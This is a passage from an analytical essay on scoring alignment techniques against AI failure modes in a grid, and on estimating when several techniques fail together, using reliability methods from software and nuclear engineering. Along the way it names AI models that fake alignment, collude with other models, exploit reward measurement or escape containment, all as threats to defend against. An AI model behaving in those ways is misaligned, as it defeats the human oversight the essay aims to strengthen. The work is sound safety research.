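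Two conditions can interact without overlapping in this sense. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) concerns reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward by exploiting flaws in how developers measure success. A badly specified reward becomes dangerous when oversight is too weak to catch the exploit. MONA, the training method in the paper's title, mitigates one kind of reward hacking but depends on good oversight. Its row would have a tick for that kind of reward hacking and a cross for weak oversight. The grid needs both columns to show that MONA depends on oversight.

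### Failure modes that nobody has listed

Even a careful list will be incomplete. Betley and colleagues published their experiment on emergent misalignment in 2025, so a grid made a year earlier would probably have had no column for it. Four of the seven techniques now have a cross in the emergent misalignment column.

A catch-all column makes room for unforeseen failure modes. Without one, Scientist AI and representation engineering together cover every column and look like a complete defence. If the grid uses ticks and crosses, every technique should get a question mark in this column, since nobody can show that a technique survives a condition nobody has described. The question marks at least keep readers from concluding that some combination of techniques covers everything.

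The column for unlisted failures needs probabilities to distinguish between techniques. A rater might give a lower chance of unlisted failure to a technique that many people have tried to break than to one that is still mostly a proposal. The grid's builder must also say whether the column includes weaknesses specific to one technique. Unlisted conditions that could defeat several techniques at once matter most for joint failure.

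Raters are likely to set these probabilities too low. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people evaluate a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their example was a car that fails to start. One of their main findings was that people were "quite insensitive" to what the diagram left out.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, investigated why people underestimate the fault-tree branch for all other causes. When other branches are removed from the tree, people transfer only part of the missing probability to that branch. A grid builder could check for the same error by hiding a known column, such as emergent misalignment, from half of the raters. If their values in the catch-all column are hardly higher than the other raters' values, both groups' values there are probably too low.

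How much a list leaves out also depends on who writes it. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, followed up an experiment they had begun in 2009, in which two teams of staff from hospitals in the same English health service trust each carried out a failure mode and effects analysis of the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams described the process in the same five main steps and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists. Their scores also differed so much that they ranked the failures differently.

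The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed, based on a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If it also found 34% of all failures, its list of 50 implies a total of about 147. The two lists together contain 83, which leaves about 64 that neither team thought of. This assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to think of. If some were more obvious than others, as seems likely, the true total is higher.

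Shebl and colleagues found 22 relevant incidents in three years of hospital records, and nine were of types that neither team had listed. Seven of the nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The sample is small, and such databases capture only a small proportion of incidents. Still, both teams had missed the very ordinary possibility that a patient might not get the drug. The equivalent in alignment is a developer who skips a safety step by accident or sets it up wrongly. Dung and Mai have a column for developers who won't pay for a technique, but none for developers who intend to use it and make a mistake.

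The hospital figures don't transfer directly to alignment. They come from two teams examining one process, and those teams listed detailed failures, whereas a grid usually has a handful of general conditions. The teams agreed completely on the broad steps of the process, so two groups of alignment researchers might agree on most of a grid's broad columns.

The hospital staff, however, were analysing a familiar process that they could observe every day. In AI, rapid technological change has left little stable scientific consensus, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), and many of the conditions in a grid concern systems that don't exist yet. Published lists already differ, partly because they have different purposes and dates. Collusion and emergent misalignment have no direct counterpart among davidad's 13 problems, while Dung and Mai have no column for a system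 that escapes from the computers meant to contain it.

Shebl and colleagues suggest that teams draw on audits and incident reports as well as their own experience. A grid builder could similarly draw on published accounts of AI systems misbehaving in tests and in use. The builder could also ask two groups to draft their columns separately before seeing each other's.

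## Scoring a cell: ticks, ordered scales, words and probabilities

Dung and Mai give representation engineering a tick under emergent misalignment because it "could likely be used to guard systems" against the problem. A builder could score the same cell in at least three other ways. The table below shows the published tick alongside invented entries that a rater who accepted Dung and Mai's reasoning might plausibly choose.

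| Scale | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Tick or cross | ✓ | The technique does not suffer from this failure mode |
| Ordered scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) | 2 | The condition weakens the technique slightly |
| Probability word | Unlikely | The technique is unlikely to fail if the condition holds |
| Probability with an interval | 0.2 (0.05 to 0.5) | If the condition holds, the technique fails with probability 0.2, but anything from 0.05 to 0.5 is credible |

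A rater could record the same belief as a tick, a point on an ordered scale, a word or a probability. The formats differ in how much of that belief a reader can recover and what the reader can calculate from the entry.

### Ticks, crosses and question marks

Ticks and crosses are quick to assign, and a reader can count them or look for columns that have no ticks.

Dung and Mai place the boundary between the two marks at a "non-negligible chance" of failure, but they never say how large a chance is negligible. A 5% chance might be negligible for a method that stops a chatbot from insulting people, but not for the last protection against a catastrophe. Two raters who both estimate 5% could therefore give opposite marks, and readers of the grid would not know that their estimates were the same.

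Question marks are even vaguer. Debate has one under safety tax because evidence is lacking, while Scientist AI has one under capability development because there are arguments on both sides. In a grid with several raters, a question mark could also mean that half of them chose a tick and half a cross. An experiment could supply missing evidence, but raters who disagree may only need to agree on what the column means. It would be better to write "no evidence", "mixed evidence" or "raters disagree" in the cell.

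### Ordered scales

A five-point scale can separate a technique that a condition slightly weakens from one that it defeats completely, but people often misuse the numbers. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems with risk matrices, which are tables that combine likelihood and harm ratings. Several come from doing arithmetic on scores that only give an order, like places in a race. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 1 to 2 need not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Adding scores makes sense only if the steps are equal, as on a thermometer, and taking ratios also requires a true zero, which weights and probabilities have.

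Suppose a builder rates two techniques as low, medium or high risk under two failure modes. Technique A gets medium twice, while technique B gets one low and one high. To compare the techniques, the builder turns the labels into numbers and adds them up.

| Numbers for low, medium and high | Total for A | Total for B | Riskier technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 4 | 5 | B |
| 1, 3, 4 | 6 | 5 | A |

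Both sets of numbers keep the labels in the right order, so neither is more correct, and the ranking depends on which set the builder picked. Averages have the same problem, because each average here is the total divided by two.

Reversing a scale can change how risks rank when their scores are multiplied. Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a survey of 30 oil-industry papers, five of which gave the worst risks the lowest scores while the other 25 did the opposite. On a five-point scale where 5 is worst, a risk that scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for harm has a product of 5, and a risk that scores 3 for both has a product of 9, so the second ranks as worse. If 1 is worst instead, the first risk scores 1 and 5 and the second still scores 3 and 3. The products are still 5 and 9, but the lower product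 now marks the worse risk, so the first ranks as worse.

Such reversals also happen with realistic hazards. Krisper repeats an example in which one fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the ounce spills arguably rate as a medium risk and the ten-pound spill as a high one, yet the ounce spills total 52.5 pounds a week.

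In failure mode and effects analysis, car makers have traditionally multiplied scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The magazine Quality Digest compares a failure that scores 10, 8 and 3 with one that scores 3, 8 and 10. Both multiply to 240, although the first failure can kill a customer and the second can only annoy one. Dahmke (2021) points out in *Use Action Priority Number instead of Risk Priority Number* that the industry's 2019 handbook discourages multiplying the scores. The handbook instead ranks failures by action priority, using a table that gives severity the most weight.

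With ordered scores, a grid builder can still rank the techniques within a column, report the median of several raters, or take the best score in each column for a set of techniques, because these steps use only the order. But they cannot show whether two techniques rated "medium" protect better together than one rated "low".

### Probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses set phrases for probabilities. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested how well people understood these phrases. They asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences from that report, some slightly altered, and estimate the probability its writers meant. Some volunteers saw only the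 words, some could also consult the table of official meanings, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each phrase.

A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The results at the low end matter more for a grid because its reassuring entries are there. Among volunteers who saw no ranges, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". With ranges beside the words, the medians fell to 24% for "unlikely" and 17% for "very unlikely". That was a clear improvement, though 17% is still outside the official range for "very unlikely". Across the four phrases, the share of estimates outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%.

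The figure of 33% may exaggerate the problem. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained a "not", which makes them hard to follow, and *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools earlier studies of people and gets about 12% for "very unlikely". But the drift towards the middle also appears beyond that one American campus. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes a later survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC's writers intended. Someone reading a grid would probably make the same mistake, and think a technique rated "very unlikely to fail" is riskier than the rater meant.

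The range should also appear in every cell, not in a legend under the grid. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the standard phrases of US intelligence agencies on 924 people and measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. The overlap averaged 66% when the official range stood in brackets after the phrase, and 32% when people saw no guidance. A link to a table of meanings made little difference. In an earlier study that offered such a link, readers opened it only one time in eight. The range should probably come before the word, too. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, a European food-safety document, describes an experiment in which "20% chance (unlikely)" led to estimates spread evenly around the right answer. When "unlikely" came first, people were more inclined to choose extreme outcomes.

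The word "possible" is best avoided altogether. Studies have repeatedly found that some people take it to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026).

That casts doubt on whether the seven-by-seven grid has a consistent boundary between ticks and crosses. Weak-to-strong generalization has a cross under collusion because collusion is a "possible" failure mode. Representation engineering has a tick under emergent misalignment because it could "likely" help, which in the IPCC's usage would leave up to a one-in-three chance that it couldn't. Dung and Mai were not using the IPCC's definitions and may have meant something much more favourable. But if their words are taken literally, the technique with the tick could be more likely to fail than the one with the cross.

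### Probabilities with intervals

Of the four scales, only probabilities let a grid's builder calculate how often techniques fail together. If two techniques each fail with probability 0.2 under some condition, and their failures are independent given that condition, both fail with probability 0.04.

The probability is the rater's best estimate of the share of models that would turn out to be unsafe if many developers each trained one with the same technique while the condition held. The interval is the range that the rater is, say, 80% sure contains this share.

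Intervals can be very wide, and multiplying them makes them wider. If both techniques have the interval 0.05 to 0.5, the joint result could be anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.25. It reaches those extremes only if both techniques are at the same end of their intervals. But a builder who publishes only the 0.04 doesn't show readers that the answer might be six times as high.

Touzet and colleagues favour quantifying AI risks where possible, but they warn of "quantitative bias", a tendency to give numbers, especially precise ones, too much weight. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* cites research showing that people's intuitive probabilities are poorly calibrated and overconfident, so the intervals in a grid will probably be too narrow, even when they look wide. Raters who can't tell 0.2 from 0.3 shouldn't give a probability as precise as 0.23.

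Raters who are reluctant to give exact figures could choose from fixed ranges, such as below 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, 10% to 50% and above 50%. The low end needs the finest divisions because a single "below 10%" category would group a technique that fails once in 11 cases with one that fails once in 10,000. The oil-industry survey found the same fault at the top of the scales it examined, where a loss of $20 million and one of $50 billion could get the same score.

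### How much failure a tick can hide

The coverage rule needs only one tick per column. Debate has a cross for capability development, collusion, emergent misalignment and evaluation difficulty, so a combination of debate and representation engineering relies on representation engineering alone in those four columns.

Suppose representation engineering has a 10% chance of failing under each of the four conditions it is ticked for, and debate gives no protection. If one of the conditions holds, the pair fails 10% of the time. If all four hold and the failures are independent, it fails 34% of the time, or 59% if the chance of failure under each condition is 20%. The coverage rule would still count all four columns as dealt with.

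Under the coverage rule, the more dangerous of two columns can even be the one rated safe. For example, in one column, a technique with a tick fails 20% of the time and the other technique always fails, so both fail together 20% of the time. In another column, both techniques have crosses, but each fails independently 30% of the time, so both fail together 9% of the time. Only the first column is safe under the rule.

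Stating a threshold would fix much of this. A tick could mean that the technique fails at most 1% of the time when the condition holds. The techniques in a set can't all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails, so their joint failure probability under that condition is also at most 1%. This is true however strongly the failures are correlated, as long as the techniques don't interfere with each other. The coverage rule then gives an upper limit on the joint failure probability for each column. However, very few techniques would earn a tick. Representation engineering would probably lose its tick under emergent misalignment, since "likely" is well below 99%.

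### Written scoring criteria

Cybersecurity has a more explicit way of filling in a similar table. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Scoring Rubric* rates the security features of products such as Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services against ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. It rates each feature as minimal, partial or significant, separately for preventing an attack, detecting it and responding to it.

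For prevention, a feature rates as minimal if it covers little of what the attack method involves, however good it is in other respects. It rates as partial if its coverage is medium or high but it acts only every few hours or days. A significant rating requires high coverage and action within seconds or a few minutes. For responses, giving an analyst useful information counts as minimal, containing the attack as partial and removing the threat as significant. Assessors must also consider documented examples of each attack, which makes it harder to give a good rating to a defence that works only in theory.

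With criteria like these, two raters who disagree can find out whether they differ about coverage or about speed. But the rubric doesn't define "high" coverage, and assessors still decide for themselves how far a weakness against some variants of an attack should lower the overall rating. The rubric also gives a minimal rating to a detection feature with "low or uncertain" coverage, so readers can't tell whether someone tested the feature and found it poor or didn't know its coverage.

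A rubric for alignment techniques could borrow the idea of coverage:

- Minimal: the technique works only if the condition is absent.
- Partial: the technique still works under some forms of the condition.
- Significant: the technique still works under every form that the builder has listed.

This would change the published mark in the running example. Dung and Mai define emergent misalignment to include cases that somebody produces on purpose. Representation engineering might well protect a developer who causes the problem by accident, but somebody who has full control of a model and wants it to misbehave could leave the safeguard out. The technique probably covers only the accidental form, so "partial" describes it better than a tick.

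### What to record beside the score

An estimate of 0.2 might come from a dozen experiments or from a hunch. The IPCC deals with this by separating the probability of a finding from confidence in it, as SCNAT's *Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties in the IPCC* explains. Confidence depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree. Similarly, under *ICD 203*, a standard from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, US intelligence analysts should explain both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment.

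Likelihood and confidence are easy to confuse. A research note from the US National Intelligence University reports that senior readers were puzzled when an assessment put both in the same sentence. A grid should have a separate field for the strength of the evidence. An interval can't replace that field, because it shows how large the uncertainty is but not whether an experiment could reduce it.

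Raters should also write down what level of AI capability they assumed. If one rater pictures a current chatbot and another pictures a superintelligence whose work nobody can check, they may give RLHF very different scores even if they agree on how well it would work in each case.

Each score needs a one-sentence reason so that later readers can tell when the reason no longer applies. If the cell for iterated amplification under emergent misalignment included a note that the tick assumes no pretraining, anyone who built a version with pretraining would know to change the tick.

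A full entry for representation engineering under emergent misalignment might look like this:

- **Score:** 0.2 (0.05 to 0.5).
- **Evidence:** weak. Researchers have linked the problem to internal patterns, but the protection is an inference from that link.
- **Capability level:** current chatbots.
- **Reason:** developers can find and weaken the patterns that go with the bad behaviour.

### Whether to use numbers at all

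It can be reasonable to leave the numbers out. Hardly any data exist on how alignment techniques fail under most of these conditions, and Touzet and colleagues accept that quantitative estimates are not always feasible and not necessarily more accurate. Budescu and colleagues note that vague words can accommodate experts who disagree. Dung and Mai also needed no probabilities to reach their most secure conclusion, that the three cheap techniques share almost all their weaknesses.

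The reply is that a developer who relies on a tick is still assuming that the chance of failure is small enough. Leaving out the figure doesn't make that assumption any safer, and it makes it harder for others to challenge. As Touzet and colleagues point out, researchers can also compare numbers with later experiments and incidents, and so find out when they were wrong. It is hard to imagine a result that would refute "non-negligible". Raters who know very little can say so by giving a wide interval, such as 0.01 to 0.9.

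The survey in the Journal of Petroleum Technology also found no published study showing that risk matrices improve decisions. That counts against ordered scores, but it is not evidence that guessed probabilities are better.

The reply seems stronger for the cells that a decision depends on than for the rest. A builder could fill the whole grid with ticks and crosses, using a stated threshold, and then ask for probabilities only in the cells that matter to the decision. Someone deciding whether to combine debate with representation engineering, and treating cost separately, would need probabilities for seven of the 49 cells: the five ticks that the pair relies on and the two crosses under dangerous generalization.

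## Marginal, conditional and joint failure probabilities

The most useful probability to put in a cell is the chance that the technique fails if the column's condition holds. For RLHF under evaluation difficulty, this is the chance that RLHF fails if judging work is about as hard as producing it. A builder could instead list techniques on both axes, so that each cell holds the chance that one technique fails given that another has failed. Both are conditional failure probabilities, so raters need to know which one to estimate.

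A developer who already uses debate and is considering adding RLHF wants to know how often RLHF fails when debate has failed. That is hard to estimate directly, because the rater has to think of every reason debate might have failed, decide how likely each one is, and then judge RLHF in each case. A table of pairs also doesn't show how often three techniques fail together. Seven techniques form 21 pairs, but 120 combinations of two or more. If the cells hold chances of failure under each condition, and the builder also has a probability for each condition, the builder can use these figures to estimate how often the techniques in each of the 120 combinations fail together.

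A technique's marginal failure probability is the average of the cells in its row, weighted by how likely each condition is. If a rater enters it in every cell by mistake, the row doesn't show when the technique fails. Marginals also go out of date sooner than the conditional probabilities in the cells. If new evidence makes evaluation difficulty more likely, RLHF's marginal rises, while its chance of failing under evaluation difficulty stays the same.

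### The joint failure formula

To find how often a set of techniques fails together, take one column at a time. Multiply the techniques' cells in that column, multiply the result by the probability of the condition, and add up the columns:

P(all fail) = Σ P(condition) × P(technique 1 fails | condition) × P(technique 2 fails | condition) × …

The vertical bar means "given", and Σ means a sum over all the conditions. The formula rests on two assumptions:

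- The conditions are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so exactly one of them holds. The grid therefore needs a column for "none of these".
- Failures are independent within each condition. Once the condition is fixed, one technique's failure says nothing more about another's.

Ignoring every other failure mode, suppose that evaluation difficulty has a probability of 0.1, and that RLHF and RLAIF each fail with probability 0.8 if it holds and 0.05 if it doesn't.

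| Evaluation difficulty | Probability | RLHF fails | RLAIF fails | Both fail | Probability × both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.064 |
| Does not hold | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.002 |

The last column adds up to a joint failure probability of 0.066. Each technique has a marginal failure probability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125. Someone who knew only the marginals and assumed independence would multiply them and get 0.016, about a quarter of the true value.

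The chance that RLAIF fails once RLHF has failed is 0.066 / 0.125 = 0.53. RLHF's failure is evidence that evaluation difficulty holds, but it doesn't cause RLAIF to fail. This evidence raises the probability of evaluation difficulty from 0.1 to 0.64, so RLAIF fails with probability 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.05 = 0.53.

The joint figure also averages two very different situations. Evaluation may be difficult for every developer or for none, because its difficulty mostly doesn't depend on who the developer is. If 100 developers each trained a model with both techniques, the expected number of joint failures would be between six and seven, but the actual number would probably be either about 64 or close to zero.

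### Where the formula comes from

The formula comes from *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), which examines how much reliability an aircraft's flight control could gain from several independently written versions of a program. In its model, inputs correspond to a grid's conditions and program versions to its techniques. An input's difficulty is the share of programmers whose version would get it wrong.

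They proved that independently written versions fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the probability that two versions fail together is the product of their marginal probabilities plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. In the RLHF example, the product is 0.016 and the variance is 0.051, which add up to the joint probability of 0.066, allowing for rounding.

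Small variations in failure probability across shared conditions raise the joint failure probability only slightly. In Eckhardt and Lee's illustration, two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, equally likely condition. Both land tails with probability 0.26, compared with 0.25 if they were independent.

The error from assuming independence can be much larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which a program fails on 0.58% of demands. If two versions failed independently, they would fail together on about 0.003% of demands, but in the example they do so on 0.37%, roughly 110 times as often. Nearly all the failures come from a few demands that most of the programs get wrong. So making individual techniques more reliable doesn't make it safer to assume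 that they fail independently.

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) extends a similar model of physical components, such as the pumps of an emergency cooling system. If one pump doesn't start, the operating environment is probably harsh, so a second pump of the same type is more likely to fail too. The environments vary in temperature, maintenance policy and so on, so they correspond closely to the columns of a grid.

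These results are averages over the versions or components that somebody might have built. Littlewood and colleagues recall a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, who collected 27 versions of one program. Groups of three versions that took a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions. A joint failure probability of 0.066 for RLHF and RLAIF would likewise describe typical implementations, and one developer's pair could be much more likely to fail together.

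### Techniques with different weaknesses

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, an input is equally difficult for every team. Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped that assumption to study forced diversity, in which a project manager makes teams work differently, for example by requiring different programming languages or testing methods. An input that is hard for one team may then be easy for another.

The joint failure probability is the product of the marginals plus the covariance, which measures whether the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative. This happens when one method tends to fail where the other works, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

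Debate and representation engineering can illustrate this, because the only failure mode for which both have a cross is dangerous generalization, which this example ignores. Suppose evaluation difficulty and early deceptive alignment each have a probability of 0.1 and never occur together, which leaves 0.8 for neither. Debate fails with probability 0.8 under evaluation difficulty and 0.05 otherwise. Representation engineering fails with probability 0.8 under early deceptive alignment and 0.05 otherwise. The joint failure probability is

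0.1 × 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.01.

Each technique still has a marginal failure probability of 0.125, the same as RLHF and RLAIF in the earlier example. But debate and representation engineering fail together less than a sixth as often as that pair, and less often than the 0.016 that independence would give. If debate has failed, representation engineering's chance of failing drops from 0.125 to 0.08, because the likely cause is evaluation difficulty, which doesn't affect representation engineering.

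It would be rash to assume that real techniques behave like this. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative correlation for a real software system. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one only in a rather contrived case. Positive correlation is also more likely in the seven-by-seven grid, where five of the seven columns have at least four crosses.

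Forced diversity can still help when the correlation is positive, because the covariance is usually smaller than the variance it replaces. Littlewood and Miller also showed that if one working version is enough, and the methods are equally good in the relevant respects, it is best to spread a fixed number of versions as evenly as possible over the methods. With five versions and three methods, a 2-2-1 split is better than 3-1-1. By the same logic, a developer with two variants of learning from feedback and one of debate should generally add a second variant of debate before a third variant of learning from feedback.

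This advice doesn't hold if the methods differ greatly in quality. Combining a version from the better method with one from a very different but unreliable method can work less well than using two versions from the better method.

### When several conditions hold at once

The columns of the seven-by-seven grid aren't mutually exclusive. A model could pretend to be aligned, collude with other models and do work that nobody can judge, all at the same time. Adding up the columns as they stand would count such cases more than once.

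A builder can restore exclusivity by treating each combination of conditions as a separate condition. Seven failure modes have 128 combinations, including the one in which none holds. No rater will fill in 128 cells for each technique, so the builder needs a rule for calculating them from the original seven cells.

The usual rule is the noisy-OR, which treats each condition that holds as an independent chance for the technique to fail. The technique avoids failure only if none of these conditions causes it to fail. Suppose debate fails with probability 0.5 if only collusion holds and 0.4 if only evaluation difficulty holds. If both hold, it avoids failure with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and fails with probability 0.7.

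That calculation assumes that debate never fails when neither condition holds. If it sometimes does, each cell already includes this background risk, and multiplying the survival probabilities counts it twice. With two conditions, dividing the product by the chance of surviving the background risk corrects this. If a technique fails with probability 0.5 under either condition alone and 0.4 under neither, it survives both with probability 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.42. Its failure probability is therefore 0.58, whereas the uncorrected rule gives 0.75.

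The noisy-OR underestimates the danger when conditions reinforce each other. Raters who can check a model's work might catch it pretending, and an honest model might not take advantage of raters who can't check. But if the model pretends and the raters can't check, RLHF could be almost certain to fail. The noisy-OR overestimates the danger when two columns partly describe the same failure, as early deceptive alignment and dangerous generalization do. In either case, the builder should ask the grid's raters about the combination directly.

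The builder also needs to know how often conditions occur together. Suppose early deceptive alignment and collusion each have a probability of 0.2. Representation engineering fails half the time under early deceptive alignment and never otherwise, while debate fails half the time under collusion and never otherwise. The two techniques can then fail together only when both conditions hold. If the conditions are independent, the joint failure probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01. If they always occur together, it is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, five times as high.

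Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies like these. They review several tools, including the Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which events affect the probability of others. An arrow from early deceptive alignment to collusion would let a rater give two probabilities for collusion, one for models that pretend to be aligned and one for models that don't.

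### What the marginals alone can establish

Sometimes a builder has a marginal for each technique and no idea how the failures are related. The joint failure probability still has limits:

- It can't be higher than the smallest marginal.
- It can't be lower than the sum of the marginals minus one less than the number of techniques, or lower than zero if that figure is negative.

For two techniques with marginals of 0.125, the joint failure probability must lie between 0 and 0.125. The lower limit rises above zero only for very unreliable techniques. If one fails 70% of the time and the other 60%, they must fail together at least 30% of the time. For the ten techniques in Dung and Mai's arithmetic, which each fail with probability 0.1, the limits are 0 and 0.1. Their two scenarios, independence and perfect correlation, are almost at opposite ends of that range.

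Knowing the cells narrows the range of possible joint failure probabilities considerably, even without assuming that failures are independent within each condition, because the same limits apply inside every column. Under evaluation difficulty, RLHF and RLAIF each fail 80% of the time, so they fail together at least 60% of the time. Since this condition has a probability of 0.1, the overall joint failure probability is at least 0.06, which rules out the independence estimate of 0.016.

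| | RLHF with RLAIF | Debate with representation engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal of each technique | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Range from the marginals alone | 0 to 0.125 | 0 to 0.125 |
| Range from the cells | 0.06 to 0.125 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Joint value if failures are independent within each condition | 0.066 | 0.01 |

The ranges from the cells don't overlap, so if the invented figures were right, debate with representation engineering would be the safer pair however strongly the techniques' failures were linked within each condition. A builder who only needs to rank two combinations may therefore not need the formula's most doubtful assumption.

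### Dependence levels from the nuclear industry

Nuclear safety analysts have a quicker way to allow for dependence. When an operator makes one mistake, the next often becomes more likely. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out five levels of dependence as part of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). An analyst picks a level by considering, for example, how close together two tasks are in time and place. A formula then turns the level into the conditional probability of the next mistake.

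The same formulas could turn a rater's verbal judgment about two alignment techniques into a number. In the table below, *p* is the second technique's marginal failure probability, and the last column assumes that this probability is 0.1 for both techniques.

| Dependence | Chance that the second fails once the first has | With *p* = 0.1 | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 0.1 | 0.01 |
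| Low | (1 + 19*p*) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*) / 7 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| High | (1 + *p*) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that all five THERP equations are versions of one formula, a weighted average of the marginal failure probability *p* and 1 (certain failure). The weight on certain failure is 0% for zero dependence, 5% for low, 14.3% for moderate, 50% for high and 100% for complete dependence. In the worked example, RLHF and RLAIF have a marginal probability of 0.125 and a conditional probability of 0.53, which gives a weight of 46%, just short of high dependence.

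The labels can mislead when a technique is very reliable. If it fails once in 1,000 cases, even low dependence raises its failure probability to about 5%, roughly 50 times as high. A rater who picks "low" because the link seems minor may not realise this, so the builder should show the resulting number next to the word.

The order of the techniques matters too. Suppose one technique fails with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.5, and a rater judges their dependence to be high. Starting with the more reliable technique gives a joint failure probability of 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. Starting with the other gives 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275, which is impossible, because the two can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails. The builder should always start with the technique that fails less often.

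According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented basis for its dependence weights and recommended revising them as data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Herberger and Boring add that the levels don't cover the range of dependence consistently. For instance, no level falls between 14.3% and 50%, and none covers cases where one failure makes the other less likely, as with debate and representation engineering in the earlier example.

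Yang and Park estimated the weights from the mistakes of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the weights ranged from about 20% to 100%, all above the handbook's value for moderate dependence. But each estimate rests on 12 to 16 runs, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. The eight include no pairs that never failed together, which would have had a weight of zero, so the figures probably overstate typical dependence.

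In their preliminary findings, dependence was higher when the two actions involved different kinds of thinking, perhaps because a diagnosis and the response that follows it are parts of one task. A rater who assumes that dissimilar techniques must have low dependence could similarly be wrong if one technique relies on the other's results.

Even with better weights, a dependence level reduces everything that two techniques have in common to one number. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation factor could capture how failures vary from input to input. The levels make most sense as a stopgap for pairs whose cells nobody has estimated, or as a check on the joint formula. If the formula implies high dependence between two techniques and a specialist would rate it "low", either the formula leaves out a relevant factor or the specialist has overlooked one.

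### The common-cause floor

Adding techniques helps much less when they share a weakness. The table below extends the RLHF example to larger sets in which every technique has the same cell values. The last column assumes that every technique is certain to fail when evaluation is difficult, and that the failure rate is otherwise still 5%.

| Number of techniques | Marginals multiplied | Joint formula, 0.8 under the condition | Joint formula, 1 under the condition |
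|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.066 | 0.102 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.051 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.00003 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.000000001 | 0.011 | 0.100 |

If the condition defeats every technique, the joint failure probability cannot fall below 0.1, the probability of the condition itself. This minimum is the common-cause floor. The only ways to lower it are to add a layer that has some chance of surviving the condition or to make the condition less likely.

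If failures are independent within the condition, cells of 0.8 seem to impose no floor and only slow progress. But a cell of 0.8 might instead mean that every technique fails in 80% of the cases under evaluation difficulty and none fails in the other 20%, which would put the floor at 0.08. Whether a column hides this kind of variation depends on how finely the builder splits the failure modes.

Engineers often estimate the floor by multiplying the failure probability of a single component by a beta factor, the chance that when one component fails, the others have failed too because of a common cause. Littlewood cites hardware work in which the available data put the beta factor between 0.07 and 0.4. If that range applied to alignment techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, the floor would be between 0.007 and 0.04. There is no particular reason to think it does, but even 0.007 is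 far above the one in ten billion chance that ten independent techniques would all fail.

The same work considers a system that needs two of its three components to work and must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If failures were independent, each component could have a failure probability of 0.018. With common-cause failures included, that probability must be below about 0.005.

The beta factor may not stay constant as techniques improve. Littlewood suggests that common faults may differ in kind from a component's own faults, in which case work on individual components would leave the common ones in place. For example, better instructions for raters might halve RLHF's ordinary failures and do nothing about models that pretend to be aligned. This would reduce RLHF's marginal failure probability without lowering the floor on the joint failure probability.

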